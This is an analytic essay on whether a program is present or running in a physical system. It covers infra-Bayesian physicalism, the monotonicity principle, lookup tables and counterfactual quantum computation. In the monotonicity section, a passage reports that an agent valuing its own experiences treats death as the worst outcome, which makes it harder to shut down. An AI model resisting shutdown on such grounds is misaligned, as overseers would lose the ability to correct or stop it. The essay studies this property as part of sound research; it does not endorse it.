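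An observer who knows that the two programs have the same output cannot use the output test to tell them apart. By the same test, P was present in a box that ran R. F's output determines A's, so by Proposition 2.15, adding A to a hypothesis about F only attaches A's output to each computational universe in α. The box fixes F's output, so α is {5,050} for F alone and {(5,050, 5,050)} for F and A together, and by this test A is present too. If the box had left several outputs open for F, it would have left the same ones open for A.

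Even if the observer described every atom in the box, she would still find A exactly when she found F. The faulty lamps are different, because a more detailed description of them could reveal a program that a rough description did not.

She can detect part of the difference by testing for a single step, such as "add the numbers from 1 to 50". If she hasn't already worked out that step's output, she will find it in the memory of a box that runs A, but not necessarily in one that runs F. As with the three adders, she still can't tell whether the box uses that output, so computationalists who think the method matters need more than the output test.

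### Predictors and programs that nobody runs

A predictor may use a shorter and cruder method to reach an answer. Suppose a predictor forecasts whether an agent will take one box or both in Newcomb's problem, and is right 90 percent of the time whichever the agent chooses.

| Forecast | If the agent's program returns "both" | If it returns "one" | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
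| One box | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The distance is 0.8, so the agent's program is present with probability at least 0.8. A predictor that ran the program 80 percent of the time and otherwise tossed a coin would produce the same figures. But the actual predictor might never run the program and always rely on what the agent has written online. In that case, 0.8 measures how strongly the forecast depends on the answer, not how often the program runs. Under the intervention test, the program does not run, because nothing in the predictor corresponds to the steps of the agent's deliberation.

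Benja Fallenstein described a puzzle about such cases. An "l-zombie", short for logical zombie, is a person who could have existed but never does. Nobody runs the program that would compute this person's thoughts, so the person is never conscious. If somebody did run the program, it would produce the words "I am conscious, so I can't be an l-zombie". Fallenstein thought this reasoning was mostly harmless, since everyone who actually has the thought is right.

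The exception involves a predictor and a coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses. After heads, the predictor asks someone to choose between greatly benefiting humanity and destroying it. After tails, the predictor asks nobody, and it provides the benefit if the person would have chosen destruction after heads and destroys humanity otherwise. When the coin lands tails, the person who hears that it landed heads is an l-zombie, yet humanity's survival depends on what that person would have said.

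Under the output test, no l-zombie can influence the world through a predictor. If a predictor acts on what a program would return, the world would be different had the program returned something else, so the program counts as present. Under the intervention test, a program that nobody runs can still make a difference, as long as the predictor works out its output in some other way.

People who discussed Fallenstein's puzzle disagreed about whether working out what a program would output already amounts to running it. One of them imagined Bob, who insists that his computer doesn't run JavaScript programs and only works out what each would output if something ran it. But a JavaScript interpreter does the same thing, and that is the usual way to run such programs. Others pointed out that a mathematician doesn't have to follow a program's endless steps to prove that it never halts. Someone who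 has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can also guess that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000.

Bob's computer goes through the program's steps and passes both tests. The guesser fails the intervention test but can pass the output test if the observer believes that one unknown rule produces all the program's answers. A different answer for 10,000 would then mean a different rule, different earlier results and a different guess. Working out a program's answer therefore makes the program present according to the output test, but it counts as running the program under the intervention test only if the work follows the program's steps.

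### Sixty-three objects in a grid

Ogren gives an example in which nothing needs to happen. For "7 times 9" to be absent from the world, nobody could enter it into a working calculator, do it in their head, or ever arrange 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. If 7 times 9 were 64, seven rows of nine would contain 64 objects.

A grid of seven rows of nine objects fails the intervention test because none of its parts responds to any other. "Seven rows of nine" and "63 objects" describe the same arrangement, so one cannot cause the other. To get 72 objects by adding an eighth row, someone has to put down nine more, whereas a calculator's machinery produces the 72 when someone enters 8 × 9 instead of 7 × 9.

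The output test's result for the grid depends on how the observer describes it. If she lists the occupied places one by one, her list could stay the same whatever she supposes about 7 times 9, giving her no reason to call the program present. If her description includes something that varies with the product, such as the reading on a scale under the objects, she finds the dependence. A more detailed description normally preserves whatever a rough one shows, but only if there is a fixed rule for deriving the rough one from it. Here the rule is to count the objects, and she has put some of the arithmetic of counting in doubt.

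### A quantum computer that stays off

In quantum mechanics, a measurement can reveal a program's output even though, by a precise definition, the computer did not run. Richard Jozsa argued in *Quantum Effects in Algorithms* that the mere fact that a computer would have given a certain result can have a measurable effect.

A quantum switch can be in a superposition of off and on, so both possibilities contribute to what happens next. Each history that leads to a result has an amplitude, a number that can be negative. The result's probability is the square of the sum of these amplitudes, so histories with opposite amplitudes can cancel.

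Suppose a computer has such a switch and an output register that starts at 0. If the switch is on, the computer runs a program and adds the program's output, 0 or 1, to the register. The experimenter turns the switch halfway from off to on, allows time for a run, and reads the register. She repeats these three steps once, then checks the switch.

If the program returns 0, the register never changes, so the two half-turns add up and the switch is certain to end up on. If the program returns 1, each reading has an even chance of showing a 1. A 1 means that the computer has run, and she stops. A reading of 0 puts the switch back to off. With probability 1/4, she reads 0 both times and finds the switch off. This result would be impossible if the program returned 0, so she learns that it returns 1.

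| History leading to two readings of 0 and the switch off | Amplitude if the program returns 1 | Amplitude if the program returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Off in both rounds | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On in the first round, off in the second | 0 | −1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 0 |
| Probability | 1/4 | 0 |

Mitchison and Jozsa (2000), in *Counterfactual Computation*, define when somebody has learned an output without running the computer. A result is a counterfactual outcome for an output if it meets two conditions:

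1. If the program returns that output, the only history with a non-zero amplitude that leads to the result is the one in which the computer is off every time.
2. If the program returns the other output, the result has probability zero.

The result in the table meets both conditions for an output of 1. Using more and smaller turns raises its probability, from about 0.78 with 10 rounds to about 0.98 with 100. *Interaction-free measurements and counterfactual computation in IBM quantum computers* (2020) presents circuits that carry out this procedure for a one-bit program.

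One could object that the computer did run in a sense, because the switch was partly on. Mitchison and Jozsa reply that the result can arise only from the part of the quantum state in which the computer was off. They compare this to Schrödinger's cat, which is in a superposition of alive and dead until somebody looks. If we find the cat alive, we accept that it is alive, despite the earlier superposition. In many-worlds terms, the computer may have run in another branch, but not in ours.

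The output test still counts the program as certainly present. If the output is 0, the experimenter always reads 0 twice and finds the switch on, and if it is 1 she never does, so the distance is 1. The intervention test is harder to apply because it assumes that each inner state has a definite value that somebody could change. Under Mitchison and Jozsa's definition, the computer did not go through its steps in the cases that end with the switch off. Someone who accepts the many-worlds interpretation can reconcile the two results, since the output test is about the whole world and the program did run in another branch.

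### Whether both outputs can be learned this way

The procedure reveals only an output of 1 without a run. Mitchison and Jozsa also describe one that can reveal either output, but it succeeds with a probability of only about 0.17 in each case. They prove that no procedure can do very well for both. If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of learning an output of 0 or 1 without running the computer, then

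p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

A history in which the computer is always off has the same amplitude whatever the program would return, because a computer that is off does nothing. No result can be a counterfactual outcome for both outputs. All successes, for either output, therefore correspond to different histories in a single set whose probabilities add up to 1.

Hosten, Rakher and colleagues (2006), in *Counterfactual computation revisited*, defend a protocol that seems to break this limit. They had published it in *Nature* earlier that year. It places Jozsa's procedure inside a second one with its own switch, and each outer round has three steps:

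1. Turn the outer switch slightly towards on.
2. Carry out the inner procedure, which can start only if the outer switch is on.
3. Check whether the computer's own switch has ended up on.

The final position of the outer switch reveals the program's output. If the program returns 0, the inner procedure turns the computer's switch fully on. The check in step 3 then nearly always finds that switch off, which resets the outer switch to off. If the program returns 1, the computer's switch stays off, the check disturbs nothing, and the small turns of the outer switch add up until it is on.

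In *The limits of counterfactual computation*, Mitchison and Jozsa calculate how this works with 70 outer rounds of 700 inner steps each.

| Output | Probability that the protocol succeeds | Probability of the history in which the computer is always off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.884 |

When the output is 1, the computer is off in the only history that leads to success, but when the output is 0, almost all of the contribution comes from histories in which it runs.

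A simpler device shows what the two sides disagree about. A photon can reach a detector along three paths, one of which goes through the computer. Two of the paths are the arms of an inner loop, and the third, outer path bypasses the loop. The computer lets light through if the program returns 0 and absorbs it if the program returns 1.

| Path to the detector | Amplitude if the program returns 0 | Amplitude if the program returns 1 |
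|---|---|---|
| Outer path | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Inner arm through the computer | 1/3 | 0 |
| Other inner arm | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability of a click | 1/9 | 0 |

A click shows that the program returns 0. Hosten and colleagues say the photon cannot have passed through the computer, because the amplitudes of the two inner arms cancel where they meet and nothing leaves the loop towards the detector. They accept that their protocol fails Mitchison and Jozsa's definition for this output, and propose a new definition that excludes histories whose amplitudes cancel.

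Mitchison and Jozsa object that we could just as well cancel the outer path against the other inner arm, which leaves only the path through the computer. They also propose adding a register that counts the computer's runs. For an output of 0, the register would mark one inner arm and not the other, so the two would no longer cancel and the protocol would fail. If the computer never ran, the register would stay at 0 and disturb nothing.

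Vaidman points out in *The Impossibility of the Counterfactual Computation for all Possible Outcomes* that the outer path and the path through the computer play symmetrical roles while the photon is on one of the three paths. The argument that the photon was not in the computer therefore also implies that it was not on the outer path, which would mean it was nowhere. He also considers weak measurements, which disturb each photon very little and give a clear result only when averaged over many photons. They would show the photon in the computer but not on the paths into and out of the loop. Hosten and Paul Kwiat replied that the measurement itself lets some light through. Mitchison and Jozsa asked what such a measurement could disturb if no photon was there before.

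This evidence counts against Hosten and colleagues, but not decisively, because it depends on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. Vaidman himself notes that Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions, supports their view. No wave travels from the loop to the detector, so the particle that arrives there must have taken the outer path.

The same question arises in later work on sending messages, where a shutter takes the place of the computer. In *Modification of "Counterfactual communication protocols" which eliminates weak particle traces*, Aharonov and Vaidman (2018) link two copies of the inner loop, so that the photon leaves almost no trace in the channel whether the shutters are open or closed. They say the method would also allow counterfactual computation of both outputs, and that it does not contradict Mitchison and Jozsa's limit because it uses the computer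 several times. That explanation is doubtful, since the limit already covers any number of uses. A more likely explanation is that the criteria differ. Aharonov and Vaidman accept a small enough trace, while Mitchison and Jozsa exclude any history in which the computer runs.

*Counterfactual communication without a trace in the transmission channel* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested the modified scheme by sending an image of 21,025 black and white pixels. Each path shifted the photons' frequency by a different small amount, and the experiment found no sign of the channel's shift in the photons that carried the message. *Reply to Comment on "Multitime Quantum Communication"* (Griffiths, 2023) rejects the question behind such experiments, arguing that one cannot assign a probability to a photon being in the channel while interference matters.

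Salih, Hance and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to "Counterfactual communication not achieved yet"*, defend their earlier scheme but accept that other definitions of a particle's presence would lead to different conclusions. They also say there arguably must be some indirect influence between sender and receiver, since otherwise no message could get through.

The output test responds to exactly this influence, so its result doesn't depend on where the photon was. Suppose detectors cover every exit of the device with three paths.

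| Where the photon ends up | If the program returns 0 | If the program returns 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector in question | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| The other exit of the whole device | 2/9 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| The other exit of the inner loop | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Absorbed in the computer | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The overlap is 7/18, so the program is present with probability at least 11/18, or about 0.61. Hosten and his critics would agree on every number in this calculation.

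### Answers and processes

In each of these cases, the output test detects that the world contains a program's answer, while the intervention test detects that some system goes through the program's process. A defender of the output test can reply that the difference matters only for short programs. The answer to 7 times 9 is easy to get without any particular process, but determining everything an agent would do in a long series of situations may require running the agent.

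Ogren similarly argues that a straight man who dislikes getting wet can conclude that he wouldn't enjoy a kiss from another man in a thunderstorm without anything having to compute the experience in full. Such a guess only narrows down the possible outputs. Knowing exactly how his brain would respond requires the whole computation.

A lookup table for an agent's whole behaviour is the obvious counterexample, but a defender can reply that the table would be too large to build for a long run. If the agent sees one of two colours at each step, a table for 20 steps needs about two million entries, which would fit on a phone. A table for 300 steps needs about 4 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program that works out each action when it is needed may be quite small.

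If such a table did exist, its origin would matter. If an engineer filled it in by running the agent on every history, the process did take place, but it ended before the table was first used. If the entries arose by chance, the output test doesn't require the agent's program to be present, so the table is no counterexample. The difficult case is a table that somebody filled in using a different program that always chooses the same actions as the agent but works in another way. An observer who knows that the two programs agree will find the agent's program present, even though nothing ever carried out its steps.

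The reply therefore also depends on the claim that very different processes cannot produce the same long and complicated behaviour. Complexity theory gives this claim only limited support, because it proves that some problems take many steps whichever program solves them, but not that every program takes the same steps. The reply makes it unlikely that anyone will come across an agent's complete set of answers without some long computation behind it, but doesn't show that the computation was the agent's own.

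| Case | Output test | Intervention test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback of a recorded run | Present, but with no place or time | Not running during playback | Worked out from the definitions |
| Lookup table filled in by running the programs | Present | Right outputs, no matching steps | Worked out from the definitions |
| Identical table that arose by chance | Not necessarily present | Right outputs, no matching steps | Worked out from the definitions |
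| Step-by-step addition, in a box that uses a formula | Present, if the observer knows that the programs agree | Not running | Worked out, using Proposition 2.15 |
| Agent's program, in a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time | Present with probability at least 0.8 | Not running | Worked out from the definitions |
| "7 times 9", in a 7 by 9 grid | Present, if the description includes the total | Not running | Ogren for presence; the rest worked out |
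| Quantum computer that reveals a 1 and ends with its switch off | Present | Not running, if a run requires the switch to be on | Mitchison and Jozsa for the run; presence worked out |
| Photon device that can reveal a 0 | Present with probability at least 0.61 | Disputed when the detector clicks | Hosten and colleagues against Mitchison and Jozsa and Vaidman; presence worked out |

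## Whether absence can be shown and presence is objective

For the lookup table that arose by chance, the output test showed only that the programs are not necessarily present. No hypothesis gives a stronger negative result in Kosoy and Appel's 2021 theory. Some hypotheses show that a program is certainly running, but none shows that it is certainly not running, because a description of the world can always be made more detailed. This limits what an agent built on the theory can want.

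### Why an unseen detail can always matter

Suppose a box runs P and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the box prints P's output on a slip of paper, and if it lands tails, the box prints the opposite. The distance is 0 for the slip alone and 1 for the slip together with the coin, as it was for the box that tossed a coin to choose its lamp's wiring.

An observer who has only the slip would be wrong to conclude that P never ran. Proposition 2.10 generalizes this. If we apply the bridge transform to the detailed description and then delete the coin from the result, what remains must also belong to the transform of the rough description. Here, what remains is a distribution in which P is fixed at 0 and the slip shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The transform of the rough description must therefore allow for P's presence, although nothing on the slip points to it. Any description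 might leave out a coin like this one, so the theory must allow for the presence of every program under every description.

Proposition 2.4 states the resulting property, called downward closure. If the transform allows a computational universe y, a set α and a physical state x together, it also allows y and x with any smaller set that still contains y. This follows from the definition because, after each swap, the transform's second condition discards whatever is outside α. With a smaller α, it discards more and leaves an incomplete version of a distribution already in the hypothesis, and every hypothesis includes the incomplete versions of its distributions. The transform therefore always allows the extreme case too, where α is just {y} and the physical world fixes the output of every program.

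If the box tosses a second coin and never uses it, an observer who adds that coin to her description learns nothing more about P. Anyone holding the slip could toss such a coin without running anything. Proposition 2.11 covers all details that, like this coin, depend on the programs only through what the rough description already contains.

Kosoy told Filan on AXRP that we can describe the universe in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and that nothing guarantees that any of these levels is the last. An agent of her kind can't rule out that something smaller than quantum fields encodes large numbers of suffering people. Most scientists would accept that this is possible but give it a tiny probability. The agent can't give it a probability because its uncertainty about unseen programs is Knightian, meaning that it doesn't weight the possibilities. When it looks for the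 worst case, a far-fetched possibility counts as much as a likely one.

### An agent that cannot object to a program

This becomes a problem when an agent wants a program not to run. The theory represents an agent's preferences as a loss, a number the agent tries to keep low. The loss depends on which facts about programs the physical world fixes and on what the programs return. Physical objects matter to the agent only through the programs they run.

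Suppose program M amounts to a happy life and program S amounts to a miserable one. The agent's loss is 10 if S runs, plus 1 if M does not run. The agent controls a machine that can run both programs, M alone, or neither.

| What the machine does | Loss if S runs nowhere else | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs neither | 1 | 11 |
| Runs both | 10 | 10 |
| Runs M alone | 0 | 10 |

A person with these preferences would run M alone, and would rather leave the machine off than run both. An agent that follows the 2021 theory assumes the worst case, which is always that S is already running somewhere. It therefore prefers running both programs to running neither, and has no reason to prefer running M alone to running both.

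Kosoy and Appel call the resulting constraint the monotonicity principle. For given outputs, the loss may never go up when the physical world fixes more facts about programs. Roughly, the more programs the universe runs, the better. An agent whose preferences break this rule gains nothing by it, because according to Proposition 3.1 it gets the same worst-case losses as an agent with a corrected loss function. The corrected loss of a world is the highest original loss among worlds that fix at least the same facts.

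Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that has no memory and can see only a red room or a green one. The universe may run G(red), G(green), both or neither. The principle requires "neither" to be the worst case and "both" the best, but an agent may rank the other two as it likes. In the table below, the agent likes red rooms and hates green ones. The numbers are invented, and the last column follows from Proposition 3.1.

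| What the universe runs | The agent's original loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 10 |
| G(red) only | 0 | 8 |
| G(green) only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

The agent would rather not exist than see only the green room, but it acts as if the two were equally bad. It also acts as if adding a green room to a world with a red one did no harm.

For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of the agent can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel propose a loss function for such an agent that treats a life that ends early as if the worst possible continuation had followed. They note that this makes a selfish agent harder to shut down. For an agent that cares about other people, the worst possible outcome is the destruction of everything it values, so no world can be worse than an empty one.

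They find this odd because people can easily imagine worlds they would call worse than nothing. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy called the principle the strangest and most controversial part of the theory.

### What Kosoy and Appel proposed to do about it

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. They favoured the response that perfect physicalist agents obey the principle but human beings are not perfect physicalists. Nothing in evolution required us to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as a special part of nature. A theory of human preferences might then need an extra component that predicts, for example, which of several copies a person will turn out to be. This would explain why people violate the principle, but it would not help anyone build a physicalist agent that shares human preferences.

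They next suggested that something is wrong with the mathematics. They mentioned a simple repair, keeping only the largest sets α, but objected that the result would no longer be compatible with adding detail to a description. They also expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

They also suggested reinterpreting the preferences. Every death is the agent's first, so the agent can never be sure what follows it. If the agent gives some probability to an afterlife, death no longer looks like the worst outcome. On this reading, people who seem to prefer death to misery actually doubt that death is the end. But many people who firmly believe that death is final still think some lives are worse than none.

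Finally, we could accept the principle and its consequences. In support, Kosoy and Appel argued that an AI system that learned its user's preferences in this form would usually still serve the user well. It would choose wrongly if its only options were destruction and something worse, but by then something else would already have gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no reason to. They noted one exception, in which a system serving several users might build a world for each, and Alice's ideal world might contain a version of Bob who is being tortured. They warned that they might have missed other failures.

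The machine that runs M and S shows how much this defence depends on competition for resources. If running S takes computing time that the agent could use for another program it likes, the agent will leave S out. If running S alongside M takes no extra resources, or if leaving S out takes any resources at all, the agent will let S run.

The principle also depends on the theory not counting copies. If each further run of S added another 10 to the loss, the machine's own run of S would increase the loss however many hidden runs there were, so the agent would avoid it. Replying to a criticism along these lines, Kosoy said that the principle also requires a form of Knightian uncertainty under which anything might be running somewhere. She and Appel chose that form because it behaves well when a description becomes more detailed. She conjectures that this behaviour matters for learning, but says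 nobody yet knows whether it is necessary.

### A rule that can show absence

Ogren's 2025 version of the theory, whose mathematics Ogren credits to Kosoy, drops the monotonicity principle. It replaces the original operation with a "conservative" bridge transform, which develops the repair that the 2021 paper had called cheap:

1. Apply the original bridge transform.
2. Keep only the least committal distributions, meaning those in which no probability could move to a larger α.
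3. Apply every possible swap of computational universes to these distributions, discarding whatever falls outside its α.
4. Add all mixtures and incomplete versions of the results.

For the gravel under a dark lamp, the original transform allows both α = {0, 1}, under which P is absent, and smaller sets, under which P is present. The second step removes the smaller sets, so P is certainly absent. The following values come from applying both definitions to earlier examples, considering only complete distributions.

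| Case | Probability that P is present, 2021 rule | Probability that P is present, 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect wiring | 1 | 1 |
| Stray current | at least 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gravel under a dark lamp | at least 0 | 0 |
| Slip of paper, without the coin | at least 0 | 0 |
| Slip of paper, with the coin | 1 | 1 |

An agent that uses the 2025 rule can want a program not to run. If its hypothesis is that nothing else in the world depends on S, leaving the machine off keeps S from running, and the agent will run M alone. The agent also no longer has to judge a world with several copies of itself by the copy that is best off. Ogren proves that the new rule can produce every internally consistent belief about which facts the physical world fixes, including beliefs that some programs are absent. Several proofs in the application to quantum mechanics use the monotonicity principle, so somebody would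 have to check whether those results still hold under the new rule.

The two rows for the slip of paper show a drawback of the change. The box ran P, but under the 2025 rule an observer who leaves out the coin concludes with certainty that it did not. The rough and detailed descriptions now contradict each other, whereas under the 2021 rule the detailed one strengthened the weak result of the rough one. A conclusion that a program is certainly absent is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the description omits nothing relevant.

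Ogren's world with a single physical state shows another problem. In that world, S is certainly absent when its output is completely uncertain, but certainly present once the agent narrows the hypothesis to S returning 0. By ruling something out, the agent has added a possibility that the wider hypothesis did not include, namely that S is present.

Under the 2025 rule, learning the output can increase an agent's worst-case loss. An agent that hates S has a worst-case loss of 0 from S while it doesn't know the output and a loss of 10 once it does. This cannot happen under the 2021 rule. By Proposition 2.9, narrowing a hypothesis can only remove possibilities from its transform, so the worst case stays the same or improves.

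That is less perverse than it looks if the agent could find the output only by running S. Ogren sees an advantage in such an agent avoiding "mindcrime", which is harming a person by simulating them in detail during a calculation. But avoiding computations that might do harm could also keep the agent from learning things it needs to know. Ogren suggests making the agent a little more tolerant, for instance by having it ignore the harm done by programs on one trusted computer.

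### Where the hypothesis gets its information

Both rules take the link between programs and physics from a hypothesis. A critic could object that this makes the test circular. We normally expect the lamp to match P's output because we think the box runs P. If we say the box runs P because the lamp would match P's output, we have assumed what we wanted to show.

An agent can come to expect the match without any idea of what it means to run a program. In Kosoy's account, the agent's prior, or initial weighting of hypotheses, allows almost any link between programs and physics but favours simple ones. The agent then updates this weighting on evidence.

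Evidence about P alone would not be enough. Suppose the agent sees the dark lamp and works out on its own computer that P returns 0. These facts fit the hypothesis that the lamp shows P's output, but they also fit the hypothesis that the lamp is always dark. P never returns 1, so no observation of P and the lamp could distinguish the two hypotheses.

The agent has to look at other programs. It can enter all 90 two-digit numbers and compare the lamp with the results on its own computer. If the lamp lights only for the 21 primes, it is not always dark. The simplest rule that fits is that the lamp shows the procedure's output for any number entered, and this rule covers 91 too.

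This removes the circularity, but the evidence is now what the box does with other inputs, which is what the intervention test examines. Changing the input isn't part of the output test's definition, but in practice somebody who finds an unfamiliar box will probably have to change its input or rely on physical laws that others established by varying similar things.

Evidence also cannot rule out every false link. One hypothesis is that the gravel in the box obeys ordinary physics, except that its grains would have lain differently if P had returned 1. Under this hypothesis P is certainly present in the gravel, and nobody could refute it, because P returns 0. It deserves little weight only because it is longer than the hypothesis of ordinary physics alone. If the exception takes 100 extra bits to state, an agent that halves the weight for each bit will give it about 10⁻³⁰ of the weight of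 ordinary physics. The theory transforms each hypothesis separately and then averages, so the probability that P is present in the gravel is at least roughly that size, which is negligible. If every hypothesis counted equally, every object would run every program, which is Putnam's result with hypotheses in place of mappings.

### Hypotheses compared with mappings

Searle held that a physical state counts as computational only relative to an observer. The output test's results are relative to a hypothesis, which is usually a milder kind of relativity. If one person reads the gravel as running P and another reads it as running Q, they expect the same behaviour from it, so no observation could favour either reading. But if two people disagree about whether the lamp follows the procedure, they expect different results when somebody enters 97, so they can find out which of them is wrong by trying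 it.

No evidence can distinguish between hypotheses that disagree only about what would follow from an output that P never returns. Only simplicity can decide between them, and how simple a hypothesis is depends on the language we write it in. Changing the language normally does little harm, because it alters the length of every hypothesis by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough evidence will outweigh. Here there is no evidence to outweigh it, so in a sufficiently strange language, the hypothesis that the gravel is linked to P would be shorter than the hypothesis that no link exists.

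A defender can answer that such a language would surely have to be contrived for the purpose, but this is the same kind of judgement that Chalmers declined to rely on when he doubted that an objective line separates natural physical states from unnatural ones. The output test does have one advantage here, which is that the agent needs a single language for everything it learns, so nobody can choose a convenient one for each object, as Putnam could with his mappings.

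### Whether presence depends on who is asking

Kosoy and Appel themselves raise a further doubt about objectivity. By Proposition 2.7, the physical world counts as fixing any mathematical fact that the hypothesis asserts. But a hypothesis is what one agent believes, so presence would seem to depend on that agent's opinions.

They reply that an agent's knowledge is itself part of the physical world. Suppose Ada has divided 91 by 7 and written her conclusion in a notebook, and Ben has not done the division. Ada's hypothesis implies that P returns 0, so P is present for her. Ben can reach a similar result without knowing the answer if his description of the world includes Ada. He only has to ask whether her notebook would look different if P had returned 1.

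| Ben's belief about Ada | She writes "not prime" if P returns 0 | She writes "not prime" if P returns 1 | P is present with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She is wrong one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | at least 0.8 |
| She tossed a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | at least 0 |

If Ben trusts Ada completely, the two agree. Kosoy and Appel argue more generally that if one agent knows that another is a rational physicalist, it must accept that the physical world fixes what the other will learn about programs. They conclude that presence may be objective in some sense.

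The bottom row shows a limit to this reply. If Ada guessed that P returns 0, her belief is still true and P is present by her own hypothesis, but Ben is right that nothing in her notebook depends on P. The reply therefore covers facts that an agent has learned, not facts it merely believes, even correctly. The bridge transform treats the two alike because it uses only the content of the hypothesis, not how the agent arrived at it.

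We can't avoid all dependence on observers by defining a program as objectively present if it is present under the true hypothesis. A hypothesis that contained the whole truth would allow only the correct computational universe. Every α would then have a single member, and every program would be present, even in a universe of nothing but gravel. Kosoy has argued that no agent can hold such a hypothesis, because an agent can't contain a full description of the larger universe it is in. But if the test gives useful results only for agents that don't know everything, we can't explain its objectivity by saying that better-informed agents come closer to the truth about presence. Past some point, learning more mathematics without tracing how it affects the physical world makes the results worse.

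### What an agreement theorem would have to show

Kosoy and Appel suggested looking for agreement theorems for physicalist agents, and listed this among the problems they did not yet know how to approach. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved the best-known agreement theorem in ordinary probability theory. If two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

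Kosoy and Appel wanted a similar theorem for practical reasons. Their agents have preferences about which programs run, so an AI system and its user could share a loss function and still want different things if they disagreed about which programs were running. They also hoped the theorem would keep an AI system from accepting hypotheses that its user could not rationally accept, such as that the system is in a simulation run by somebody who wants to manipulate it.

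An agreement theorem for physicalist agents would need to cover more than Aumann's does. Two such agents have different source code and may describe the physical world in different terms, one by its atoms and the other by its lamps. Their conclusions can still be compared because, once the agents drop their physical descriptions, both sets of conclusions are about the same programs. The theorem would have to show that these conclusions converge as evidence accumulates, even if the agents measure simplicity in different languages. Convergence is most likely to fail for the links that no evidence can test.

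The theorem would also have to allow for agents that have done different calculations. If Ada works out an output that Ben has not, the theorem should imply that Ben will count the program as present once he learns how she got her answer, but not if she guessed. It would also have to exclude trivial agreement, such as that between two agents who both know every output and therefore find every program present everywhere.

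How difficult this is depends on how absence is treated. Suppose Ada describes the slip of paper and the coin, while Ben describes only the slip. Under the 2021 rule, Ada finds that P is certainly present, and Ben finds that it is present with probability at least 0. These results are compatible, so Ben can adopt Ada's without retracting his own. Under the 2025 rule, Ben is certain that P is absent. Ogren's change makes agents' preferences more human, but it also allows two agents with accurate descriptions of the same box to contradict each other. An agreement theorem for that version would have to show that, with enough evidence, neither agent keeps omitting a coin that matters.
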